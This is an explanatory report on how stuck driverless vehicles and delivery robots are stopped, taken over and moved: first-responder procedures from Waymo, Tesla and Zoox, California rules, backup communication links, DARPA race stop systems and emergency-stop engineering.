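In a press release of 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report.

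### Redwood City, August 2025

Remote help can fail even when the connection works and somebody answers. In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, California, disrupted traffic on Interstate 280, and a Waymo robotaxi with a passenger inside got stuck while trying to pass stopped cars. According to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, the company's remote assistants tried to free the car but could not. Waymo then called 911 and asked for officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger.

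The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that a highway patrol officer called Waymo's dispatch, which authorized the officer to take the wheel. The officer drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and parked it at a park-and-ride lot, where a private tow truck later collected it.

Neither account explains why the assistants' advice failed. The route is a likely reason, because police can send cars against the normal direction of traffic in an emergency, but driving software is normally built not to do this. The tool that Waymo described to Congress in 2026 would not have helped either, since it only moves a stopped car forward at fixed steering angles. A remote driver might have turned the car around slowly while officers held back traffic, but an officer in the driver's seat could see more and steer without a delay.

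TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of Waymo cars and move them out of traffic during emergencies.

### Clearing a stopped car to drive again

If the car can still drive, somebody or something has to decide when it is safe to restart. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined this step, which they found that regulations and technical standards leave largely unspecified. The sequence they describe has three main steps:

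1. A health check establishes whether the cause of the stop has gone and whether the car can still drive normally.
2. The car proposes a manoeuvre for rejoining the traffic.
3. The remote operator checks the proposal and accepts it, or chooses another.

The European Union lets a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to interact with the system before the vehicle resumes, so a vehicle that restarts on its own checks alone could satisfy the European rule but not the standard.

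German and Swiss rules go into more detail:

| Situation | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| The car proposes one or more manoeuvres | The operator checks them and accepts one | The same |
| The car asks for another manoeuvre | The operator must suggest one, which the driving system must accept | Kröger and Brettin describe no such duty |
| The driving system cannot move the car | The operator switches the system off if necessary | Only a driver at the scene may move the car |

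In Germany, the operator must approve the car's proposals, and the car must approve the operator's. This protects against a mistake by either, but the car stays where it is if they disagree. Wolf and colleagues noted in 2025 that Germany still prohibited remote driving as a way to help automated vehicles, so an operator could not take over the driving. Under the Swiss rule, a car with a failed driving system needs a person at the scene even if its cameras, steering and connection all work.

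Some decisions are difficult under any of these rules. Suppose a faulty component has stopped a car in a motorway lane. The operator can leave it there, with fast traffic approaching from behind, or let it try to reach the shoulder. But the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on roads where it could not stop at an acceptable risk.

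Their analysis identifies the choices but doesn't measure how often each arises. They listed almost 30 reasons for a stop and worked through five of them in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight specialists. They considered only privately owned cars. Their warning about information also applies to fleets, because the operator has to judge the condition of a car that has just failed mainly from data the car itself sends.

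California also prohibits remote staff from making a vehicle move during a traffic stop or inspection unless a police officer directs them to.

According to Waymo's letter, an alert reaches an operator about 100 milliseconds after a collision, but the car is designed to pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. Koopman recommended the opposite after the Cruise crash.

### Backups for a lost link

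Voice links and remote control don't work if the car cannot communicate. The California DMV requires companies to monitor their driverless test vehicles through a "redundant communications network" and to describe what happens if the link fails. The rules do not specify how independent the backup has to be, although its independence makes a large difference.

Suppose a car can use two mobile networks, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each network's failures have a common cause, such as a blackout that disables a mast they share, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. These outages are also likely to come during emergencies, when the cars most need help.

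A satellite link doesn't depend on local masts but needs a clear view of the sky, so it fails in tunnels and parking garages and can be unreliable between tall buildings. A signal through a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds each way between vehicle and operator. That delay is acceptable for advice but poor for remote driving. Satellites in low orbits have a much shorter delay because they are closer. Some phones can already send emergency texts by satellite, and a message of that size could carry a command to pull over, but not the video an operator needs to check the scene.

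Priority service helps when a network is working but overloaded. FirstNet, the American mobile network for emergency services, puts emergency traffic ahead of other users'. A robotaxi company with similar priority could get a command through a crowded network, but not through a mast without power. Regulators would have to decide whether commands to a stuck robotaxi should take priority over other people's calls.

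A first responder could also connect the car to the internet by using a phone as a hotspot, with the car's data encrypted so that the phone only passes it on. This would help if the car's modem had failed or if the phone's network had better coverage. Police radios have far less capacity. Many American digital models carry about 9,600 bits per second, so a signed command of 200 bytes would take 0.17 seconds, but a 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds. Over such a radio, the operator could send "pull over" but would have to rely on the officer's description of the road.

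None of the seven companies mentions satellites, priority service or a responder's equipment in its letter to the senator. The table compares the options.

| Backup | Status for driverless cars | Helps with | Does not help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant mobile connection | Required for driverless testing in California | One network failing | A blackout or dead spot that affects both |
| Second operations centre | In use at Waymo and Zoox | A centre losing power or staff | A car that has lost its connection |
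| Satellite | Possible, but not reported by the seven companies | Failed masts, remote roads | Tunnels and garages |
| Priority service | Possible, but not reported by the seven companies | Overloaded networks | Masts without power |
| Responder's phone or radio | An idea only | A failed modem in the car | Places where the responder has no signal either |

All these routes lead to the company's own systems. Waymo automatically moves work to another centre if one fails, but centres that run the same software can fail together. If the Wuhan outage began in Baidu's servers, a second mobile network or a satellite link would only have connected the cars to the same broken system, and people at the scene would still have had to move them.

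## Moving a driverless vehicle by hand

In a manual takeover, a person at the scene overrides the automated driving system and moves the vehicle with its physical controls. A robotaxi is harder to move this way than an ordinary car because it might drive off while the person approaches, and its controls may not work until the company releases them.

Companies publish guides for first responders. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers its Jaguar I-PACE robotaxis. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) covers a version of the Model Y, and its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) covers a two-seater that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) covers a four-seat robotaxi that has no steering wheel and can travel in both directions without turning around.

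The steps are roughly the same in each case. The table shows how they normally work and what changes if the car has lost its connection or all its power.

| Step | Normally | Without a connection | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Call the company first | Block the car in first | Stay out of its path, since it can still roll |
| Confirm the mode | Check the lights and dashboard, or ask the staff | Check the lights and dashboard | No signal to check |
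| Stop the wheels | Chocks | Chocks | Chocks |
| Open a door | Use the button or handle, or ask the staff to unlock it | Use the button or handle, or break a window | Use the mechanical release inside, often after breaking a window |
| Deactivate the driving system | Ask the staff | Cut the power | Already off, but cut the power in case it returns |
| Verify | Try to change gear, or ask the staff | Try to change gear | Not possible |
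| Drive or tow | Either | Tow or push | Tow |
| Hand back | Tell the staff | Wait for a company crew | Wait for a company crew |

### Keeping the car still

Tesla recommends that responders contact its staff and ask them to immobilize the car before approaching it. If responders can't reach anyone, they should first "cage" the car by blocking its front, back and sides with objects that its cameras can see. Traffic cones work only if the cameras and software still detect them, so a patrol car is a better barrier.

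Each company has its own signals to show whether the automated driving system is on. On a Zoox robotaxi, green indicators on the body mean the system is on, while orange, purple or unlit ones mean it is off. When the system on a Tesla Model Y is off, the hazard lights flash at about twice their normal speed. On a Waymo, responders look for the letter P on the dashboard, which shows the car is in Park.

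Some of these signals become less reliable when the connection fails. According to Tesla, the Model Y also flashes rapidly when it has a connection or hardware problem and is trying to pull over, so a flashing car may be parked and safe to approach or still driving itself. Zoox's staff can play a recorded message outside the car to tell people that it won't move, but only while it has a connection.

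Wheel chocks, the wedges that keep a parked vehicle from rolling, work without power or a connection. Waymo recommends them in every case, because a car can roll whether or not its driving system is on.

Keeping a door open is the simplest way to stop a Waymo or Tesla from driving itself, and both companies advise responders to do this while they work. The car detects the open door, so this should work without a connection as long as the car's electronics work. Waymo's cars also won't drive autonomously in Park, with the parking brake on or after an airbag has deployed. Tesla's cars disengage and park when a door opens or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt.

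If the doors are locked and nobody answers the phone, a responder may have to break a window. The Model Y's front doors have mechanical release handles inside. Zoox's emergency release handle is also inside, next to glass that responders can break. After a crash, Zoox's powered doors work for only about five minutes before the 12-volt batteries run down. The Cybercab's doors open upwards and become heavy without power, so somebody has to hold or prop them open.

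Cutting the power is a more drastic way to stop the car. On a Waymo, responders cut two 12-volt cables under the hood. The gear selector and parking brake need 12-volt power, so a crew that cuts the cables to make the car safe can no longer release the brake and drive it away. Tesla's cars have a "First Responder Loop", a cable that responders cut in two places so that the ends can't touch again.

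The Cybercab is particularly awkward if it has power but no connection. Its main loop is under the hood, which only Tesla's staff can open while the car has power, and they do it remotely. If they can't, Tesla sends a crew. Without a connection, responders have to cut through interior trim to reach a second loop behind the passenger seat, or pry off panels from outside. If the car has no power, they can open the hood themselves with a 48-volt supply, but not with an ordinary 12-volt jump starter.

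### Who has to give permission

Anyone can keep a Waymo or Tesla still by opening a door, but driving it away requires the company's consent. A responder calls Waymo's hotline or starts a call from inside the car by pressing a button on the steering wheel. They identify themselves and ask the staff to authorize manual mode. To check that manual mode is on, they try to shift gear or switch the car off, since neither is possible while the driving system is in control.

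Tesla asks responders to let its staff try to move the Model Y remotely first. If that fails, a responder in uniform can show a badge to a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors, and a Tesla employee can then grant access to the controls. On a Zoox, only a remote operator or a Zoox crew at the scene can switch off the driving system.

| Vehicle | Keeping it still | Releasing it | If the company can't help |
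|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo I-PACE | Open a door | Waymo's staff must authorize manual mode | Tow or push, probably damaging sensors |
| Tesla Model Y | Open a door | Tesla's staff must grant access to the controls | Tow with all wheels off the ground |
| Tesla Cybercab | Open a door | Tesla's staff help responders push it | Tow with all wheels off the ground |
| Zoox | Chock the wheels | Zoox's staff must switch off the driving system | Push with a vehicle, or tow |

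Calling the company may not help if the car is offline. If the car's modem has failed, an officer with phone reception can still talk to the company's staff, but they probably can't send their authorization to the car.

Even with a connection, the wait for permission varies. SFist (2025) cites a June 2023 fire department report of a Waymo that blocked a fire engine in San Francisco's North Beach and took more than eight minutes to enter manual mode. Police apparently got control much faster in January 2025, when they drove two stuck Waymos away from the streets around the new mayor's inauguration party. SFist argues that having to call the company seems unnecessary when lives are at risk.

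Tesla has since made its staff easier to reach. Its 2025 plan gave first responders only the general roadside assistance number, but its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) also lists a dedicated line for them.

### Driving, towing and handing back

Once a responder has control of a Waymo or a Model Y, driving it is fairly ordinary. The Model Y has a gear selector on its touchscreen and another on the ceiling console, and it doesn't move until the driver presses the accelerator. The responder also has to check what is under the car. The Austin Chronicle reported that in October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose, and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water.

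Towing a Tesla with its wheels turning can overheat the motor and, in rare cases, start a fire, because the turning wheels make the motor generate electricity. Tesla therefore wants all four wheels off the ground during transport. Its staff can put a Model Y into "Tow Mode", which lets a truck winch the car for up to 30 feet at less than 3 miles per hour. If the car rolls faster than 5 miles per hour or its low-voltage power runs down, Tow Mode ends and the parking brake comes on.

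Waymo also prefers a flatbed truck, but it tells responders who can't contact the company in an emergency to use whatever "appropriate means" will clear the road, so they needn't wait for an answer.

To hand a Tesla back, responders remove the chocks and other obstacles and tell Tesla staff they have finished. If they have disabled the driving system, a Tesla employee must review the incident before switching it on again. This review keeps the car from driving off as soon as someone closes the door, but a car without a connection has to stay parked until it reconnects or a crew arrives.

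### The Austin shooting

The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026 shows that a manual takeover can work quickly but helps little when several cars are in the way. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. from West Sixth Street, where a gunman killed three people and injured 15. About eight minutes later, according to ambulance commander Roger Patterson, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. The car was near the scene to pick up a passenger and had got stuck during a U-turn. The ambulance took another route.

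The officer who scanned the car's QR code then drove the car into a parking garage. Based on a bystander's video, the Texas Tribune reports that this took about a minute and a half from the officer's arrival, though it also says "within two minutes" in the same article. Axios's timings match the shorter figure. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

These times are compatible because they cover different periods. The ambulance service counted from the first emergency call to the blockage, the video shows how long the officer needed, and Waymo's figure also includes the wait for the officer. The police confirmed that the video was genuine, but the officer's times come from the video, not a police log.

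Waymo's three-minute figure covers only the car on Nueces Street. Minutes later, firefighters setting up a corridor for ambulances found four or five more Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion chief Matt Holmes told city council members in April that fire and police crews tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light changed several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

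At a minute and a half per car, one officer would have needed seven and a half minutes to drive five of these cars away. Remote staff can release several cars at once if enough staff are free and the connection works. Without a connection, the officers could have kept the cars still but probably couldn't have driven them.

The ambulance service said it resolved the problem quickly and without significant effect on patient care, and city officials said the same of the blockage on Nueces Street. Council member Paige Ellis objected that calling Waymo was a poor use of responders' time in an emergency. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, pointed out that four years earlier a police officer would have had no way to get into such a car and move it.

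The city had also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene, but Patterson said the actual exclusion zone was much smaller. A larger zone might have kept some of the cars away, so nobody would have had to move them.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

An officer can't drive a Zoox or an ordinary Cybercab away, because neither has a steering wheel or pedals. The officer can only hold the vehicle in place with chocks, push it, have it towed or ask the company to move it remotely.

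How easily people can push a car depends mainly on its parking brake. A Zoox robotaxi weighs 2,650 kilograms. If its wheels turn freely on a level road, the resistance is about 1.5% of its weight, or roughly 390 newtons, which two people can overcome. If the brakes lock all four wheels, friction with dry asphalt is about 70% of its weight, or 18,000 newtons, and moving it requires a heavy vehicle or a winch.

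Zoox says even its own crew at the scene can't release the robotaxi's electronic parking brake, so tow crews put skates (small wheeled platforms) under all four tyres and winch the vehicle onto a flatbed truck. If no Zoox crew is there, responders may push it with the reinforced bumper of a police car or fire engine, at the risk of damaging its sensors. At a training session in Las Vegas, Zoox advised responders to pull the vehicle rather than push it, according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*. When responders there asked whether they could shut it off manually, they were told that they couldn't yet, but that Zoox was working on it.

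People can push a Cybercab a short distance if it is in neutral, has low-voltage power and shows no signs of fire or electrical damage. Tesla asks uniformed responders to get its staff's help with this and be ready to show identification to the car's camera. If the power runs low, the parking brake comes on, which keeps a failed car from rolling into traffic but makes a Cybercab with a flat battery among the hardest to move by hand.

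Some of Tesla's test Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla wants responders to call before touching one of these cars, so they shouldn't assume that a visible steering wheel will work.

With a working connection, Tesla's staff may be able to drive a Cybercab remotely, as they can other Tesla robotaxis. Zoox's staff can only advise the driving system. If the connection is down, the practical options for either vehicle are to leave it in place or bring in a truck.

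### What California requires

California's 2026 DMV rules require a company to give police officers and firefighters access to a manual override system only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" with one, so they do not require every robotaxi to have an override. If a vehicle has one, officers and firefighters must be able to immobilize or move the vehicle as an emergency requires, and the company must train them to use the system.

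An earlier draft did not include this condition. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV records several objections to the draft:

- The federal road safety regulator, not the state, has authority over vehicle equipment and design.
- Companies that build vehicles without manual controls might be unable to comply.
- Published instructions for an override could help people misuse it.

The department said it added the condition to bring the rule into line with state law. As a result, a company can avoid the duty by building a vehicle without an override, even though such a vehicle may be the hardest to clear from the road.

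Such a company must still publish instructions for clearing the vehicle from the road. The instructions must enable responders to "drive or otherwise safely remove" it, which can include towing, so a plan for a vehicle without a steering wheel can comply.

The phrase "independently or in concert with" remote staff leaves open whether responders must be able to do this alone. Waymo's guide covers cases where nobody can contact the company. Zoox's lets responders push the vehicle when no Zoox crew is available, but its towing instructions begin with a call to confirm that the driving system is off, so a responder who follows them exactly can't start towing if nobody answers. Both guides date from before the rules took effect, and Zoox could add instructions for a failed call in a later version.

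### A steering device for emergencies

A small steering device stored in the dashboard until needed could let responders drive vehicles that have no ordinary steering wheel. Xie and Lin (2025) designed one, called HALOGRIP, for robotaxis in 2035. They developed it with the car safety supplier Autoliv for their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Next Generation Steering Device*.

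A responder would unlock the car by holding an identification tag to the pillar beside the door, then hold the tag to a control device in the dashboard. A motor would push the device out. The responder would turn it to steer, tilt it forward to accelerate, pull it back to brake and pull it further back to reverse. The buttons for parking and for calling remote staff would be large enough to press with gloves on. Scanning the tag again after parking would end manual control.

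Xie and Lin would limit the car to 15 km/h to reduce injuries and make it less useful to a thief. They allowed five minutes in total, with three to get the car ready and two to drive it up to 500 metres.

The students based the design on interviews with four firefighters at two stations in Gothenburg. None of the firefighters had dealt with a robotaxi, so the students described scenarios in which one blocked an emergency response. They also presented Waymo's procedure and a redesigned version without revealing where either came from. One firefighter thought guidance from a remote assistant could reduce mistakes. Most objected to needing the company's consent, because a network failure could leave them sitting in a car they could neither move nor shut down. They also doubted they could hear the assistant clearly at a noisy scene.

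The firefighters said their existing methods don't always work. A fire engine can push a car forwards or slightly to one side, but the angle is hard to control between parked vehicles. A winch needs space and a solid anchor point, such as a tree. Firefighters who work on the ground wanted a stuck robotaxi to drive away as soon as possible, while commanding officers preferred it to stay put until they could deal with it. All of them wanted some control over its movements.

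Xie and Lin then tested parts of their design with a few people. An ambulance worker tried two foam models and found it easier to remember how to accelerate and brake with the one that tilted from a lower point. A firefighter used a later foam model with a simulated display. He or she hesitated at first because there were no pedals, but the instructions on the display helped. The firefighter was also unsure whether the tag had unlocked the door, so the students enlarged the icon and added text.

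Nobody drove a car with the device, so the tests don't show whether a stressed person could steer and control speed by hand at the same time. The interviews are good evidence of what worries firefighters, but the students did not interview any police officers, who often move stuck robotaxis in the United States. The students also left the detailed mechanism for future work.

The device could move a car that has lost its connection, provided that the car can check the tag by itself and has a working motor, steering and brakes. The device also needs power from the dashboard, so a robotaxi with a flat battery would still need a tow truck.

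### The case against letting responders drive

One objection is that most police officers and firefighters have little practice with these vehicles. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 first responders from over 150 agencies in person. It also offers a free online course, which GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, helped launch. These figures don't measure how many trained responders could carry out the procedure a year later.

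Training becomes harder as the number of companies grows. The four guides for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox vehicles already total at least 140 pages, and each vehicle has different signals and release procedures. One of the Gothenburg firefighters said that if every company gave them 30 pages, they would do nothing but read. A standard procedure would probably help more than additional training, since responders may go months without using any of these systems.

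Sudden movement is a more serious danger. A responder has to walk up to a car that may still be on, as the San Francisco officer did in 2022 before the car drove forward again. Chocks and an open door reduce this risk, but someone has to approach the car to use them. After taking over, the responder could press the wrong pedal or select the wrong gear. A low speed limit in manual mode, as in the Swedish design, would make such mistakes less harmful.

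Waymo advises responders to look inside the car and call its hotline to find out whether anyone is there. If nobody answers the hotline, they can only look. Moving the car could worsen a passenger's injury, but leaving it in a fast lane exposes the passenger to a crash from behind. The responder has to weigh these risks at the scene and, where possible, should get the passenger out before moving the car.

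A passenger may also be the only person nearby for a long time, as in Wuhan. Xie and Lin decided not to let passengers use their device, because it would be hard to establish who was responsible if one of them stole or crashed the car. This restriction is reasonable in a city where police arrive within minutes, but less so on a remote road.

It can also be unclear who is responsible when a responder moves the vehicle. The California DMV's testing rules define the "driver" as the person in physical control when the vehicle isn't driving itself, which seems to include a police officer who takes the wheel. The definition doesn't establish who pays if the officer hits another car. Tesla says it is not responsible for damage during transport, including damage from the skates or dollies that crews may need when the wheels won't turn. An officer may therefore hesitate to move a car even when it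 is physically easy to move.

Remote consent gives the company a record of who took control and when, and makes it harder for a thief to drive the car away. An offline alternative would have to provide similar protection, for example by recording the takeover in the car and limiting the car's speed. Companies could keep the call to their staff as the normal procedure and allow an offline takeover only when the car has lost its connection. A thief might then block the car's signal, so the car would still need to check who is asking for control.

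## Stopping and freeing robots

A machine should check a person's identity before letting them drive it away, but anyone may need to stop it. Many robots therefore have an emergency stop, a control that halts the machine safely and at once, whatever its software is doing. The stop protects people from a moving robot, but it doesn't get the robot out of the way and can make it harder to move.

### The button and its circuit

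ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop work at all times and override the machine's other functions. People should also be able to press the button without thinking through the consequences.

In the traditional circuit, a small current runs through closed contacts in the button and powers an electromagnet, which holds the motors' main switch closed. Pressing the button separates the contacts and cuts the current to the electromagnet. A spring then opens the main switch, and the motors lose power. A broken wire also cuts the current, so it stops the robot instead of disabling the button.

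An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), requires the button to force the contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring, and then latch in the pressed position. The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable. Designers may also use ropes, bars or handles. A bar running around a delivery robot would let people stop it from any side.

This circuit contains no software, so it still works when the robot's computer has frozen. IGVC, a competition for student-built ground robots, requires a hardware-based stop with a red button at least one inch wide at the rear of the vehicle, two to four feet above the ground. ISO is less strict and refers designers to separate standards for programmable safety electronics.

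### Three ways to stop

The machinery standards distinguish three stop categories. The 2006 edition allows only the first two for an emergency stop. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the third as an additional control function.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, with brakes if necessary | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off |
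| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

A moving machine can stop sooner if its motors brake before the power is cut. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second, and its wheels turn freely without power. If the power is cut immediately and rolling resistance is 2% of the robot's weight, it slows at about 0.2 metres per second squared and coasts for 1.67² ÷ (2 × 0.2), or about 7 metres. If its motors first brake at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 70 centimetres, but this requires working motors and electronics.

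A vehicle that loses power can still stop if its brake is designed to engage without power. Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes such a brake on a driverless car built for a desert race. A powered actuator normally worked the brake, but if the actuator lost power, a gas spring pressed the brake hard enough to stop the car quickly.

### Why a reset must not restart the robot

After an emergency stop, the robot must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, usually by twisting or pulling the button out. The reset itself must not restart the robot, only allow a separate command to do so. Otherwise, a person who released the button on one side of a robot could set it moving while somebody on the other side had a hand in the wheels. The 2006 edition adds that people can reset a stop only where they triggered it, and that the machine can't restart until they have reset every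 button they pressed.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots but not ordinary cars, has the same rule for emergency stops. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no danger. A delivery robot that paused for a dog can therefore drive on, but one that a passer-by stopped with the emergency stop button has to wait for a reset and a start command.

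If the company has to send the command to restart a robot, pressing the stop button on one that has lost its connection may strand it until a crew arrives. That is worth it when the robot is about to hurt someone, but not when it is merely in the way. Pranksters can also misuse a button that anyone can reach.

### The DARPA races

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, faced an early version of the problem that cities have now. It invited teams to build driverless vehicles of almost any size and design for a March 2004 race from the Los Angeles area to Las Vegas, and its staff had to be able to stop all of them. An April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* describes two kinds of stop.

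| | Normal stop | Disable stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Radio | Radio, or a button on the outside of the vehicle |
| What happens | The vehicle's computer brings it to a prompt stop | The stop shuts down the engine and whatever else is necessary, such as the fuel pump |
| Systems afterwards | On | Off |
| Restart | When the stop signal ends | Preferably only after someone unlatches the stop at the vehicle |

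The normal stop resembles category 2, and the disable stop resembles category 0. Officials could use the normal stop to hold a vehicle for a few minutes without ending its race, and the disable stop if the normal one failed. At least one outside button had to be visible and within reach of a person standing anywhere around the vehicle, and people had to be able to press it safely while the vehicle moved at walking pace. The labels were in English and Spanish.

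Each vehicle also needed flashing amber lights, visible from all sides, and an intermittent warning sound. Both had to operate whenever the vehicle could move by itself, including when it had stopped to calculate a path. They had to run for at least five seconds before it moved and turn off once an emergency stop had brought it to a halt. Such signals would also help someone approaching a stuck robotaxi tell whether it had paused or somebody had stopped it. However, as with a turquoise lamp, an unlit light may only mean that the battery is dead.

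The sound had to reach 119 decibels at ten feet. In the open, sound drops by 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, so this one would still measure about 99 decibels at 100 feet. That is acceptable in a desert but not outside bedrooms. A pavement robot could keep the five-second delay and use a much quieter sound.

DARPA also had rules for vehicles that stopped and didn't start moving again. Every vehicle needed a clearly marked, easily accessible way to put it into neutral so people could push it aside. If a vehicle didn't move within ten minutes after officials restored its normal-mode link, they could treat it as disabled and move it out of other vehicles' way, which also disqualified it.

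### What happened in the 2007 race

In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, 11 driverless vehicles shared the streets of a former air base in California with cars driven by people. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues) describes how a DARPA driver followed each robot in a chase vehicle and could "Pause" or "Disable" it by radio. A paused robot could continue on command, but disabling a robot shut off its engine, and its team then had to recover it.

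Pausing worked well for untangling vehicles if officials released them in the right order. Cornell University's car pulled out to pass a queue and met another robot coming the other way. Officials paused both, then released the oncoming robot before Cornell's car. They soon had to do the same with a third robot. The officials could see the whole scene and control each vehicle separately.

Pausing a robot could also create a hazard. On a road with two lanes in each direction, officials paused a slow robot so that a faster one could pass it. The faster robot's software did not handle changing lanes at the start of such a road when a stopped vehicle was in the destination lane, and the robot began to merge into the paused one. Officials paused the faster robot just in time to prevent a collision.

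Remote control did not free every vehicle. The Register's *Living with robots* (2007) reports that Cornell's car kept starting and stopping for about 15 minutes, moving only an inch or two at a time. DARPA then let team members drive onto the course and reset it. Freeing the car took people who knew the machine, even though it was moving so slowly that stopping it would have been easy.

### When the stop signal itself is lost

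A radio stop can work in two ways. The controller can send a signal only when somebody wants the robot to stop, or it can continuously send a signal that permits the robot to move, so that the robot stops when the signal disappears. With the second design, the robot also stops if the controller's battery runs flat, the frequency is jammed or an antenna breaks. EU rules require this design for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

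A later DARPA contest, in which robots explored tunnels and caves, used the first design. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes three layers of protection: each team's own wireless stop, a radio receiver supplied by DARPA and a stop control on the robot. The receiver weighed 9 grams, and every mobile robot over half a kilogram had to carry one. When the receiver picked up the encrypted stop signal, it latched, and the robot had to stop safely within 30 seconds. DARPA staff could then go in and collect the robots.

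If the receiver received nothing, the robot kept going. This made sense underground, where rock blocks radio and a robot that stopped at every loss of signal would not get far. But radio could not stop a robot that was out of range, and a failed receiver might look the same as one that had received no command. Switching the robot's power off and on also cleared the latched stop, so a brief electrical fault could have erased the command. The other two layers offered some protection against this.

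The main drawback of stopping on silence is false alarms. Suppose a controller sends ten permission messages a second, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. If the robot stops after five missing messages in a row, the chance that any given message starts such a run is about 1 in 100,000. With 36,000 messages an hour, the robot would stop for no reason about once every three hours. If it waits for ten missing messages, this would happen about once in 35 years. At 6 km/h, the robot would travel another 80 centimetres during the extra half-second. Real radio losses come in bursts, for example behind a parked lorry, so false stops would be far more common than in this example, but a slightly longer wait can still prevent many of them.

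The EU regulation goes further for autonomous mobile machines that have a remote supervisor. These machines must not be able to operate when their supervisory function is inactive. Read strictly, this rule would stop a delivery robot in the middle of a crossing as soon as it lost its network connection. Under the same regulation, manufacturers must also ensure that losing a connection does not lead to a hazardous situation, which is an argument for letting the robot reach the far pavement before it stops.

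### Why stopping is not freeing

In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the car stopped on top of a woman, and firefighters had to lift it to free her. Releasing the brakes would not have helped, because the car's weight was on her and rolling it off could have injured her again. For such cases, ISO's standard requires that the emergency stop not impair functions that release trapped people.

When a robot is only blocking the way, whether people can move it depends on its brakes and weight. The table assumes level, dry pavement, with rolling resistance at 2% of the robot's weight and sliding friction at 70%. An adult can push steadily with perhaps 200 to 300 newtons.

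| Weight of robot | Force needed with wheels free | Force needed with wheels locked |
|---|---|---|
| 35 kg | 7 newtons | 240 newtons |
| 75 kg | 15 newtons | 520 newtons |
| 250 kg | 50 newtons | 1,700 newtons |

One person can drag the lightest robot even with its brakes on. The heaviest would need six or more people, or one person if the brakes are released. Such a heavy robot is realistic, since Pennsylvania allows delivery robots that weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) before loading.

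Lifting a robot is harder than pushing it. British guidance on manual handling suggests that a man should lift no more than about 25 kilograms at waist height, and less from the ground. For two people, the suggested limit is two thirds of their combined individual limits, or about 33 kilograms. Starship Technologies' small six-wheeled robots weigh about 35 kilograms empty, so even two people are at the limit.

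ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025), draft rules for a European trial of outdoor robots, sets separate requirements for stopping and freeing robots. An emergency stop must apply the brakes firmly enough to hold the robot on a slope. Robots over 75 kilograms should have towing points at the front and rear, or hoist points if towing is impossible, and their wheels or tracks need a mechanism that lets them turn freely. If a robot fails to respond to the stop command, the organisers will halt it by other means, even if this damages it.

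Some release mechanisms need the same power that the emergency stop cuts. Overbot, a team in DARPA's desert race, built a manual mode in which a person could release the brakes with a switch and drive without the computers. It worked only with the battery connected and all three emergency stop buttons released. A helper who had pressed a button to make the vehicle safe would have had to release it again before moving the vehicle. A mechanical release avoids this problem, but a robot on a slope may roll away when someone uses it. A spring-loaded handle that frees the wheels only while someone holds it would reduce this danger.

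Gears can hold a robot even when its brakes are off. Back-driving a motor, or turning it from the wheel end, multiplies the motor's friction by the gear ratio. If a robot has six wheels, each 10 centimetres in radius and driven through a 50:1 gear by a motor with 0.05 newton-metres of friction, each wheel resists a push with 0.05 × 50 ÷ 0.1 = 25 newtons, for a total of 150 newtons. With 200:1 gears the total would be 600 newtons, and a 35-kilogram robot would slide before its wheels turned. A clutch between each wheel and its gear solves this by letting the wheel turn without the motor.

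A robot arm's joint brakes usually close by spring force and need electricity to open, so cutting the power locks the arm in place, even if it is pressing someone against a wall. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, requires that people be able to move the joints without drive power in an emergency. Some small arms have a slipping clutch that lets a person force a joint to move. On larger arms, rescuers need to support the arm before opening the brakes one at a time, because a 30-kilogram section would otherwise drop.

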